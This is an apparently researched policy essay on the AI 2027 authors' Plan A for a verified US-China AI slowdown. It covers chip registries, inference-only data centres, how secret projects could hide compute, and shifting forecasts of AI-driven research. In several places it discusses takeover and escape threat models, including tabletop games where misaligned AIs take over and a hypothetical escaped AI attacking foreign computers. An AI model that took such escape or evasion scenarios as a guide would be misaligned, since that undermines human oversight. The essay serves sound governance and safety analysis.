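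Favourable replies to an essay don't amount to an agreement, and if Kokotajlo is right that the companies haven't slowed down, the subscribers may struggle to show any harm. But the suit could still discourage companies from discussing a common limit. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, also quoted by thezvi, suggests using section 708 of the Defense Production Act to create an industry group with a narrow exemption. The group could set safety standards and enforce coordinated delays. The AI 2027 authors' options mostly avoid the problem because the government would impose the limits, so the companies wouldn't need to agree with each other.

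Still, the subscribers reasonably suspect that a slowdown might suit the leading companies. Karpf points out that when Amodei called for a slower race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

Government limits could also protect the leaders. Under a percentage cap, a company with twice as much compute as its rival would still have twice as much for research. Reserving 70% of compute for customers would probably lower prices, which would please users but hurt smaller AI companies that compete with the leaders' models. Exempting smaller companies from the cap would help them catch up, but the government would have to bring them under it before they reached the same dangerous capabilities.

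## Could the United States and China agree to slow down together?

Limits on American companies wouldn't bind Chinese ones, so under Plan A the two governments would slow down together and check each other's compliance. The AI 2027 authors compare Plan A with alternatives that differ in who controls the pace of AI development and how much time is left for safety work.

### Plans A to D

Marsh described four plans in his December 2025 guest post, and Kokotajlo described a slightly different set to 80,000 Hours in July 2026. The table combines the two sets.

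| Plan | Who controls the pace | What America does about China | Time gained for safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both governments, each regulating its own companies | Agrees on a slowdown that each side can verify | About ten years |
| B | The US government, with cooperative companies | Races, and sabotages Chinese AI projects | Perhaps a year or more |
| C | Mainly the companies, with modest safeguards | Races, but gives up some of its lead | A few months |
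| D | The companies | Races at full speed | None |

The labels have shifted a little. Marsh calls Plan B "burn the lead", meaning that America builds a lead and then uses it up on safety research. Kokotajlo uses the phrase for Plan C. He also has a Plan S, for "shut it all down", which bans developing new AIs but lets people keep using existing ones.

Marsh thinks a takeover, by AIs or by people using them, is at most about half as likely under Plan A as under Plan B. He objects to Plan B mainly because nobody knows how the race would end. America could try to impose its will on the world, or hand control to AIs that might be misaligned. China could see either coming and escalate towards war. The two countries might still reach a deal, but only after years of hostile chip production, which would make the deal harder to verify. He considers Plans C and D worse still because at least one company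 would probably rush ahead and build a misaligned superintelligence.

He also considers Plan A the least likely of the four. The authors put the chance of something like it at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* gives their individual estimates as 3–15%. The ranges may differ because they were given at different times. Lawfare notes that Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate, and the authors were still correcting the scenario in September, according to TIMEWELL (2026).

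Kokotajlo gives Plan A roughly a 15% chance of ending in total catastrophe. He would accept those odds because he thinks people would more likely than not lose control of AI if the race continues.

### From a deal in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the two governments hadn't acted, as AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* explains. The deal that delays it has four principles:

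- Buy time. Companies may keep improving AI, but they may not let AIs automate research so fast that it causes an intelligence explosion.
- Make AI research totally transparent.
- Spread AI widely. Companies in several countries catch up with the leaders, and nobody has a monopoly.
- Make progress reversible. If the deal collapses, the data centres built under it are destroyed.

Kokotajlo regards buying time as the most important principle, followed by transparency. The main stages are:

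- 2027–2028: The US government funds verification equipment and asks more of AI companies. AI becomes the top issue in the 2028 election.
- 2029: The United States and China make the deal. Companies stop training new models for about six months while engineers convert existing data centres to inference only.
- Early 2030s: Training resumes in new, monitored data centres. Both countries raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same time and by the same amount. Most major countries join what becomes known as the Consortium.
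- About 2035: Development pauses at AIs that match top human experts in almost every profession. Billions of them work on alignment in data centres built to contain them even if they are misaligned.
- 2037–2038: Lie detectors for people and AIs become reliable, and alignment becomes a science with standard methods.
- 2040: Governments give trusted AIs the final say over nuclear weapons and similar dangers, while people keep making policy. Superintelligence follows.

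The last date, 2040 for superintelligence, is the least firm. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander says that superintelligence follows so quickly for the sake of the story, and that he would give the trusted AIs until 2100 if they needed that long to be sure it was safe.

Life would still change quickly during the slowdown. The American economy grows by more than 80% a year from 2033, and by 2036–2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, reports that the Consortium limits the growth of robots and compute to fourfold a year. Governments make companies buy permits for both, and they pay every citizen a dividend. The reviewer expects growth of 30–60% a year instead, and thinks the robot limit would be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A limit per person would favour China, while one based on existing numbers would favour whichever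 country had more robots at the start.

Alexander gives several reasons for not waiting much longer than 2040. Arms control agreements tend to break down. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, by his count. A secret project would also have more time to catch up, and better chips and algorithms would eventually let people train dangerous AIs on equipment a university could afford.

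### What each side would give up

The United States would give up its chance to reach superintelligence alone. It would admit Chinese inspectors and publish most of the research behind its lead, though it would keep more compute than China throughout. China would have to reveal where its chips are, admit American inspectors and give up any hope of secretly overtaking the United States.

Both countries would also give their rival power over their new data centres, an arrangement the authors call mutually assured compute destruction. Each country's chips could be built to stop working unless they regularly received a code from the other. Since either side might suspect a hidden flaw in this system, Kokotajlo would add a cruder method, in which America builds its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia and China builds its own in a country such as Canada. If the deal collapsed, each could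 seize the other's sites without attacking its homeland, and the owners would probably destroy the chips first.

Canadians might not want to host something that China owns and America might seize. Kokotajlo replies that another country could take Canada's place, and that host countries would gain money, access to AI and some power over how it develops.

He expects China to want a deal once it realises that it is losing and can't catch up in time. But he suspects that Chinese leaders don't yet take loss of control seriously and think time is on their side. He guesses that America is less likely than China to agree because America is ahead. In a reply to *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, one of the authors acknowledged that if China caught up, America would have more reason to agree and China less. The best time for a deal may therefore be while each side still doubts that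 it will win.

### How each side would check the other

Plan A assumes that both governments will cheat if they can. Each has to find out how many AI chips the other has, where they are and what it uses them for.

1. **Build a registry of AI chips.** It records the owner and location of every chip above a certain power. Only a few companies design such chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can follow new ones from the factory. Sales records help to trace older chips, and spy agencies can look for data centres, which are large and give off a lot of heat. The US government could start with its own country, possibly using its power to demand information under the Defense Production Act.
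2. **Put the chips in licensed data centres.** Inspectors from the other country visit these sites and compare the chips with the registry.
3. **Convert existing data centres to inference only.** They can keep serving customers with models from an approved list but can't train new ones.
4. **Confine training to new data centres.** These make their research public.

The third step is the hardest technically, because the same chips can do both training and inference. One method relies on training moving much more data between racks of chips. A rack only needs to receive and send text to answer a question, while training a large model requires many racks to keep exchanging updates to its parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Engineers could therefore remove the fast cables between racks and limit the speed of the remaining connections.

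Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, and a rack is allowed to send 10 megabytes a second. One full update would take about 28 hours to send, and a training run needs many thousands of updates. But some training methods compress the updates about 146-fold and send them only once every 30 steps. A rough calculation suggests that the limit would slow training that uses these methods only about tenfold. Nobody knows how well such methods work for the largest models.

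Inspectors would therefore also check what the chips compute. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which devices called network taps record the data passing between chips. The inspectors then repeat a random sample of the calculations on a separate computer with no network connection. If the approved model gives a different result, the data centre was running something else.

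Random sampling makes this practical. If inspectors repeat one calculation in every thousand, and a cheater runs 5,000 forbidden ones, the inspectors have a more than 99% chance of catching at least one. They could also install sensors that measure power use and interview staff, so that a cheater would have to fool several independent checks at once.

Kokotajlo points out that the two countries could start without any of this equipment. They could switch off the data centres and send people to feel whether the chips were cold. But the world would lose its AI for the 6 to 18 months that he thinks a crash programme would need to get monitored data centres running. He estimates that the initial hardware would cost a few billion dollars and that monitoring would add 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. Companies would presumably fight a shutdown much harder than a surcharge of that size.

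### How many chips could a cheater hide?

Alexander reports that the authors expect inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips. In the scenario, the world has compute equal to about 200 million H100s (Nvidia chips introduced in 2022) at the start of 2029, and about half of it goes to AI research. The table shows how much compute a single secret project could have if it got every untracked chip. The last column is calculated as if progress depended only on compute.

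| Share of chips tracked | Hidden compute, in H100s | Time to match one year of open research at the early 2029 level |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 200,000 | 500 years |
| 99% | 2 million | 50 years |
| 98.5% | 3 million | 33 years |
| 95% | 10 million | 10 years |

In practice the secret project would be faster, because it could copy published algorithms and wouldn't have to repeat other people's failed experiments. Alexander says the authors expect the untracked 1.5% to need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion. That is far less than the 33 years in the table but still long enough for their plan.

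Alexander also writes that America could be confident of monitoring at least 98.5% of China's chips, which is a much stronger claim than monitoring 98.5% of the world's. If it were true and China had a tenth of the world's compute, or 20 million H100s, China could hide at most 300,000. But if all 3 million of the world's untracked H100s ended up in one Chinese project, they would equal 15% of China's total.

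The scenario's supplement on secret projects, which a reader quotes under the AI Futures Project post *Additional research for Plan A*, measures China's hidden compute as a share of the world total. If America carries out the plan competently and China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, the authors are 80% confident that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving clear evidence of cheating. Their median is 1.5 million H100s, before allowing for the chance that someone finds the site later.

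A project that size would also need somewhere to put the chips. The authors considered a case in which the Chinese government hides a data centre under a hydroelectric power station, with compute equivalent to about 500,000 H100s. That many H100s would draw about 350 megawatts, not counting cooling, though newer chips would need less power for the same compute.

The reader who quoted the supplement wasn't reassured. By one estimate, a human brain does about as much computation as a single H100, so 1.5 million H100s might be enough for a superintelligence if somebody found an algorithm as efficient as the brain. Kokotajlo responds to this kind of worry by arguing that if a small secret project could reach superintelligence in two years, the big companies could probably do it in a few months, so the present race would be even more dangerous. That is a good reason not to continue the race, but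 it wouldn't make the treaty easier to enforce.

### Export controls and smuggling

American limits on chip sales to China encourage smuggling and give China a reason to make its own chips, which would be harder to trace. The limits might still help by leaving China with fewer chips to hide, and Marsh accepts that they would be useful in a race if superintelligence is close.

Kokotajlo worries that chip smuggling could ruin a deal that both sides wanted. If the Chinese government didn't know where all the smuggled chips were, it couldn't prove that it had no secret project. He would either enforce the export controls properly or repeal them, and doesn't feel strongly about which.

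Anthropic takes the opposite view. In a post about AI leadership in 2028, the company calls the controls "incredibly successful" and says Chinese companies have stayed close partly by exploiting loopholes. Both sides could be right, because controls that slow China down in a race may still make a later deal harder to verify. Marsh prefers a compromise in which America sells China chips with built-in verification equipment. He also finds controls on chipmaking machines somewhat more promising, since they delay China's own production.

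### Research the deal would need

Alexander thinks the verification technology could be ready in one to two years. Much of it still has to be developed:

- **Tamper-resistant hardware.** Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, lists unsolved problems such as building taps that can handle enough traffic and making them in large numbers. He wants a trial conversion of a data centre to inference only. Another idea is to wipe the chips' memory regularly so that nobody can build up a new model there, but in an early test this took about 24 hours per rack and seems to have left over 100 terabytes untouched.
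- **Ways to check without stealing secrets.** Inspectors who repeat a calculation might see customers' messages or a company's methods. Kokotajlo suggests a sealed device containing the inspectors' own AI, which would examine everything, report only whether the site had broken a rule, and then be destroyed.
- **Detection of hidden sites.** The authors disagreed among themselves about how well secret projects would do, and think more research could improve their estimates a lot.
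- **Trained inspectors.** Marsh wants an agency with a few thousand vetted installers and auditors, who would practise on small American data centres.
- **Limits on algorithms.** The authors think about 1% of useful compute is outside large data centres. The deal needs some way to stop better algorithms from making that 1% dangerous.

The AI Futures Project is considering prizes for such research. *Verification for International AI Governance*, from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, agrees that work done now could make later agreements cheaper and less risky for security. It is more pessimistic about detailed rules for mobile devices such as weapons, which suggests that robots would be harder to count than chips in data centres.

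### If the deal breaks down

According to Friedman, the authors estimate a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years. A collapse might leave the world worse off than if there had been no deal. Plan A holds back algorithms but lets countries build far more data centres, and the researcher Tom Davidson compares this extra compute to dry tinder. At the maximum growth rate, compute would increase 64-fold in three years. If the two countries then started racing again, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year might take weeks.

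The authors' remedy for cheating is to destroy the new data centres, but governments might hesitate once their economies depended on them. A country under nuclear attack has little left to lose by retaliating, whereas a country that punished a cheater would lose its own data centres too. Kokotajlo replies that punishment should require a large sacrifice, because otherwise governments would threaten each other's compute over every trade dispute. He admits that if America decided it could build superintelligence safely, other countries might let it go ahead because they thought it would probably be fine.

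Davidson would do the reverse, restricting new data centres while letting algorithms improve. If that deal failed, companies would still need years to build more compute. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative, but prefers his own version because nobody can uninvent an algorithm. He also thinks that existing safety methods are more likely to fail on new kinds of AI than on larger numbers of the current kind, and that plentiful compute would make it easier to use a safe design that was ten times less efficient.

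The team has run about ten tabletop exercises in which the players start out wanting something like Plan A. On average, these ended better than its other exercises. But in about two of them, the players restricted compute without opening up the research, and alignment made little progress. A new American government then removed the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. In another, the AIs were aligned, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. Ten games can't show how long a real treaty would last, but these failures support the authors' view that slowing down isn't enough by itself.

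### Can ideas spread without chips?

The simplest way for Plan A to fail would be for someone to publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on ordinary computers. A commenter on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* expects this to happen and complains that Plan A's transparency would speed it up. He wants governments to restrict what AI researchers can tell each other, much as the United States has restricted military radar research since the Second World War.

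One of the authors replied that Plan A already tries hard to slow the search for new algorithms. He was open to stricter rules, but feared that censorship would leave the public less able to judge the risks. Another commenter pointed out that secrecy would not stop the two governments from learning about a dangerous algorithm if their inspectors worked in each other's laboratories, and either government could then use it in secret.

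How serious this is depends on how much algorithms can improve without large experiments. Another participant in the discussion estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is roughly right, controlling data centres would also slow algorithmic progress, though one lucky discovery in the other 10% could still be enough.

### Who would decide?

Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't assume the political change the policy requires. In Plan A, an American president who understands the danger takes office just in time. One reader thinks a real president who was that worried would be more likely to nationalise the AI companies, which would be popular and easier to explain than a treaty.

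Kokotajlo answers that political limits can change quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union became allies within months of Hitler invading the Soviet Union. In several of the team's roughly 100 tabletop exercises, the United States and China agreed to shut down AI after a disaster, although usually too late. These examples make a deal imaginable, but they suggest governments may need a disaster to persuade them.

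Kokotajlo has accepted a criticism from the researcher Richard Ngo, who thinks the plan gives too much weight to China when many Americans already want strict rules at home. Kokotajlo now wishes that in the scenario America had regulated its own companies first and then asked China to do the same. China would be more likely to believe a government that had already accepted some of the burden.

The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A is only half a deal because it explains how the countries would watch each other but not how they would make decisions. Suppose a Chinese company develops an AI that keeps learning as it works. American experts think this will defeat existing safety methods, but the Chinese regulator disagrees. Plan A provides no court or vote to settle the matter. America could complain, threaten tariffs or, as a last resort, destroy the new data centres.

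One author replied that transparency and bargaining would still be much better than the current situation, and invited critics to suggest a better system. But the deal has no provision for a case where only one country's regulators approve a dangerous AI by mistake. This is a serious gap because the authors think Plan A is most likely to fail through a mistaken approval.

### Surveillance and tyranny

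Many readers objected that tracking chips would require an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Alexander replied in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, on Astral Codex Ten, complaining that people in the technology industry treat ordinary regulation as if only a world dictatorship could enforce it. The registry would cover specialised chips in large data centres, so inspectors wouldn't need to look at anyone's laptop.

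This answer to the surveillance objection is convincing as long as dangerous AI needs a large data centre, which depends on how fast algorithms improve. Alexander himself warns that if university equipment became sufficient, stopping people from using it might take measures that look authoritarian.

A president could also abuse the system by using the power to approve algorithms and allocate compute to hurt opponents. Kokotajlo thinks Plan A would make dictatorship less likely, since nobody would have a large lead and outsiders could see what goals companies gave their AIs. He also stresses that it has no global regulator. These are good reasons to think a secret takeover would be less likely, but courts and Congress would have to deal with a president who openly used the approval process to favour friendly companies.

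### A stricter treaty

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, proposed an agreement that is closer to Plan S. The United States and China would again lead it, and inspectors would again track chips and check how people used them. But this agreement would limit the size of training runs and ban research that brings superintelligence closer, until people could develop it safely. The researchers accept that verification might leak sensitive information and that industry and financial markets would suffer.

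| | Plan A | The MIRI proposal |
|---|---|---|
| More capable AIs | Allowed, up to a ceiling that rises over time | Prevented by limits on training |
| Research towards superintelligence | Public, and slowed down | Banned where dangerous |
| Existing AIs | Stay in use | Stay in use |
| Superintelligence | Expected around 2040 | No date |

The MIRI proposal deals more directly with the problem of ideas. It would also leave much less to regulators' judgement, because they wouldn't have to decide each year whether slightly stronger AIs were safe. But banning research would require monitoring researchers as well as chips, and it is hard to separate the banned research from ordinary computer science. The reviewer of Plan A expects that slowing AI research tenfold would take "fairly massive and intrusive" surveillance.

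Kokotajlo's main objection to a shutdown is that it wouldn't last. A secret project could also keep advancing during a shutdown, whereas under Plan A the open projects can speed up to stay ahead of it. He says he might switch to Plan S if he were convinced that countries could keep such a deal for decades. People who think alignment will take that long have more reason to prefer the MIRI proposal, since ten years wouldn't be enough.

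### The talks of 2026

International meetings in 2026 mostly favoured light regulation. On 2 September, all members of the G20, including the United States and China, endorsed non-binding guidelines called the Carolina Principles. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that the principles ask governments to avoid creating new AI regulators. But Plan A would need large inspectorates in both countries. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes an earlier meeting where an international scientific panel warned that by the time the evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act. The United States sent only working-level officials to that meeting.

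After a summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's December column *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control".

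Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks mentioned this. Even if both countries kept the promise, it would cover the use of AI in war and wouldn't stop either from training a more powerful model.

The incident channel may be the most useful result so far. If an AI escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, officials could use the channel to explain what had happened before China took it for a deliberate attack. Kokotajlo imagines Plan A as hundreds of officials in constant contact, as in a wartime alliance, and a regular dialogue could grow into that. But neither government has announced inspections, a limit on training or a count of its chips. Marsh suggests that both countries start by sharing information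 about their AI progress and letting each other verify their large data centres. They haven't agreed to do this, and it wouldn't limit training.

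## Do the recommendations depend on the forecast being right?

Plan A gives the United States and China until 2029 to agree on a slowdown. In November 2026, four months after publishing it, the AI Futures Project's forecasters concluded that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. If they are right, the plan's timetable is too slow. If progress is much slower, the most drastic proposals would require great sacrifices to prevent something that wasn't about to happen.

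### How the dates moved

When AI 2027 came out in April 2025, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians were later. The two can differ because a forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still give later years a combined 60% chance. Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were 2031, according to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, an Asterisk article that three of the authors wrote with two of their critics in late 2025. The medians are for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do, but faster and more cheaply.

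The original timelines model extrapolated from METR's measurements of task length, meaning how long people need for the tasks an AI can complete. In one version, each doubling of task length took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 45 months (4.5 divided by 0.1), so task length becomes infinite within four years, whatever its starting value. A critic who reviewed the model in 2025 objected that the forecast depended far more on the shape of the curve than on what current AIs could do. One of the authors accepted some of his points and promised changes to the write-up.

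New models also fell behind the curve. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, reported that GPT-5 succeeded 80% of the time on 25-minute tasks. A reader replied that the faster curve in AI 2027 reached four hours by the end of 2025. To match it, the task length would have had to double more than three times in under five months.

By the time of the joint article, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2030, Lifland's to 2035 and Larsen's to 2033. They attributed the change to events since publication and to improvements in their model.

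In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecast dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. That spring, Todd thought it was too early to tell whether AI progress had accelerated. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he wrote that Anthropic's Mythos model looked like a jump, but it was a single data point, and an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it.

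In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) hardly changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, but they stopped relying only on task length. Nobody knows what task length corresponds to an Automated Coder, or even whether any finite length does. They now preferred to estimate how many times faster AI makes software engineers and extrapolate the gain over normal speed. On this measure, going from 1.5 times normal speed to 2 times counts as a doubling, because the gain rises from 0.5 to 1.

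The sharpest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) rushed out *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in response to a METR estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. From this they calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. (If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI causes 80% of the extra 0.9, the result is about 1.7.) Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large a speedup by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their model. They now put the AI-driven speedup five months ahead of the one in AI 2027.

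All the post's authors now think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

They reached these dates by several methods. Simple extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched the 1.7 figure, and a later median when they also required a smaller speedup in May. The methods draw heavily on data about one company, Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The authors also analyzed why the old model failed, but they call that analysis highly preliminary.

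In about a year, Lifland went from a median forecast of 2035 to thinking that AI may well automate research in 2027. The forecasters deserve credit for publishing their mistakes, but a policy that makes sense for only one of these dates would be hard to defend for long.

### Which proposals need a date?

The table compares the downsides of adopting the main proposals if AI research never accelerates sharply with the downsides of adopting them late if it does.

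| Proposal | Cost if progress is slow | Cost of a late start if progress is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Some false alarms and lawsuits | Insiders keep quiet while a few people decide |
| Disclosure of capabilities and safety cases | Staff time and a few lost secrets | The public learns of a dangerous model months later |
| AI experts in government | Salaries | Officials spend the decisive months learning the basics |
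| Research on treaty verification | A research budget | Neither country can check the other |
| Caps on research compute | Delayed products and scientific uses | Research speeds up before the cap applies |
| US–China treaty | Foreign inspectors, lost trade secrets and a smaller American lead | Both countries race through the most dangerous period |

The first four recommendations impose a small enough burden that people can support them without believing the forecast. For example, someone who gives an intelligence explosion this decade a 5% chance might still want the engineers who would see it coming to be free to report it.

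Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress recommend a narrow disclosure rule and whistleblower protection. These legal duties are also low-regret, because they are useful even if AI only produces ordinary fraud and accidents. Publishing almost all research, as Plan A proposes, would not be low-regret, because companies would have given up their trade secrets for little benefit if progress was slow.

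The joint article in Asterisk is the best evidence that these proposals don't depend on the forecast. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen wrote it with Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists whose *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Nicholas Carlini, another computer scientist, brought them together after a workshop in July 2025. He, Larsen and Kapoor had spent two days there looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

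Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people will still outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They think building strong AGI would require a lot of feedback from the real world, which would limit its speed. Still, they agree with the AI 2027 authors on these points:

- Nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI as possibly misaligned.
- Current AIs should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or data centres.
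- Developers should report in detail on why they believe their systems are safe, and independent auditors should evaluate the systems during and after training.
- Employees who report dangers need stronger protection, and independent researchers need legal safe harbours.
- Governments should build up the expertise to follow the industry.
- Rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic.

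The agreement on secrecy is the most surprising. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think AI research by AIs would lead to superintelligence, but they still want information about new capabilities, safety incidents and training rules to reach the public quickly.

The list includes neither a cap on compute nor a treaty. The two sides also disagree about what happens once AIs become superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely on several means of control besides alignment, but the AI 2027 authors expect those to fail. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. Shared support for transparency is therefore not a compromise on slowing down, and the AI 2027 authors consider the proposals that both sides accept far from sufficient.

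### The costly proposals

A compute cap makes much more sense if an intelligence explosion is close, because the year that Larsen and Dean hope to gain from a 15% cap would be worth little if no explosion were coming.

Waiting for certainty is also risky, because some of the preparation takes longer than the forecast allows. Alexander estimates that a crash programme on treaty verification started in December 2026 would finish between December 2027 and December 2028, probably after the date the team now expects for a superhuman AI researcher. Lifland and colleagues therefore put an industry-wide pause before the international agreement. That order depends heavily on the November forecast, and someone who still believed the late-2025 medians would expect to have time for the agreement first.

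Officials who can't decide between the forecasts can prepare for the slowdown without committing to it. They could fund verification research, draft a bill and train auditors, none of which stops a company from training a model. They would then need a way to tell when to go further.

### Acting on measurements

Under Lifland's conditional pacing, limits apply only once tests or risk estimates show they are needed, so people who disagree about dates can agree on the rule in advance. Even Narayanan and Kapoor have written that they are more likely to be wrong if AIs start improving themselves. The two were working with the AI 2027 authors on measurements that could show which view is right.

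Anthropic's safety policy already has a trigger of this kind. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, for the company to consider AI progress "dramatically accelerated", overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. AI, rather than growth in compute, must also plausibly be the cause. In early November, Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on its Anthropic study, thinks it already has.

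A trigger has to be based on some measurement, and the main candidates are the length of tasks AI can complete, how much it speeds up research, and how good its research judgement is.

### Task length

METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, and measures each task's length by how long the people take. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR also calculates horizons for 80% success, which are much shorter. For GPT-5 in August 2025, the horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%.

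*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can complete doubles every 3.6 months. If that continues, AI would be able to complete tasks that take a working year, about fifty times longer, after roughly 20 months.

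METR also added tasks that require judgement, and the models did much worse on these. In one task, the models designed new tests of AI capabilities, none of which METR's employees considered useful. In another, they scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports. Developers can train a model on mathematics and code by automatically checking its answers, but they can't easily do this for a choice of research direction, which might take months to prove good or bad. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the results.

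Work inside AI companies may be closer to the judgement tasks than to the rest of the tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark time horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizon on AI 2027's curve was more than 110 times as long as either company's.

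A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings. If the length of real tasks also doubled every 3.6 months, real work would be about 18 months behind the tests. That would move the forecast from 2027 to 2029, not to the 2040s. Naam's stronger point is that the gap is growing. The evidence is that OpenAI's internal horizon increased much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict, but that is only four months of data.

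Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, got a similar result on a smaller scale. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that score highest on its index of AI capabilities.

### How much faster is research at Anthropic?

A company could also measure the speedup itself. The speedup is closer to what the AI 2027 authors worry about, and measuring it doesn't require anyone to decide which tasks represent research.

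The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying how much faster the company was improving its models. They held about fifteen interviews and examined benchmark scores, training compute and data on how employees use AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that an index combining many benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

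Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. This could be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR's overall judgement was "around twice", but it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. They guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

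Cotra explains why a doubling of overall progress is a bigger change than it sounds:

1. Overall progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. If algorithms normally account for half of it and compute keeps growing at its usual rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If they account for two thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Allowing for uncertainty about the speedup and its cause, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
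2. Finding algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. To go 2 to 3 times as fast with the same compute, a company needs 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the company needs still more labour to keep up the pace. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is 10 times.

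The algorithm figure of 2 to 3 is the most comparable to AI 2027's AI research multiplier, which reaches 3 in January 2027 in the story. By that comparison, Anthropic in October 2026 was at most a few months ahead of OpenBrain. Lifland and colleagues get five months because they compare overall progress.

Anthropic's employees informally report that internal models speed up their work about 12 times, close to Cotra's 10. But staff surveys have a poor record. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report that used a survey to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. METR found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes a similar complaint about an earlier productivity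 figure, asking what the exact question was and how long people spent answering.

### Research judgement

AI 2027 treats the judgement needed to pick good experiments as one of the last limits on automated research. Two recent benchmarks test different parts of that judgement.

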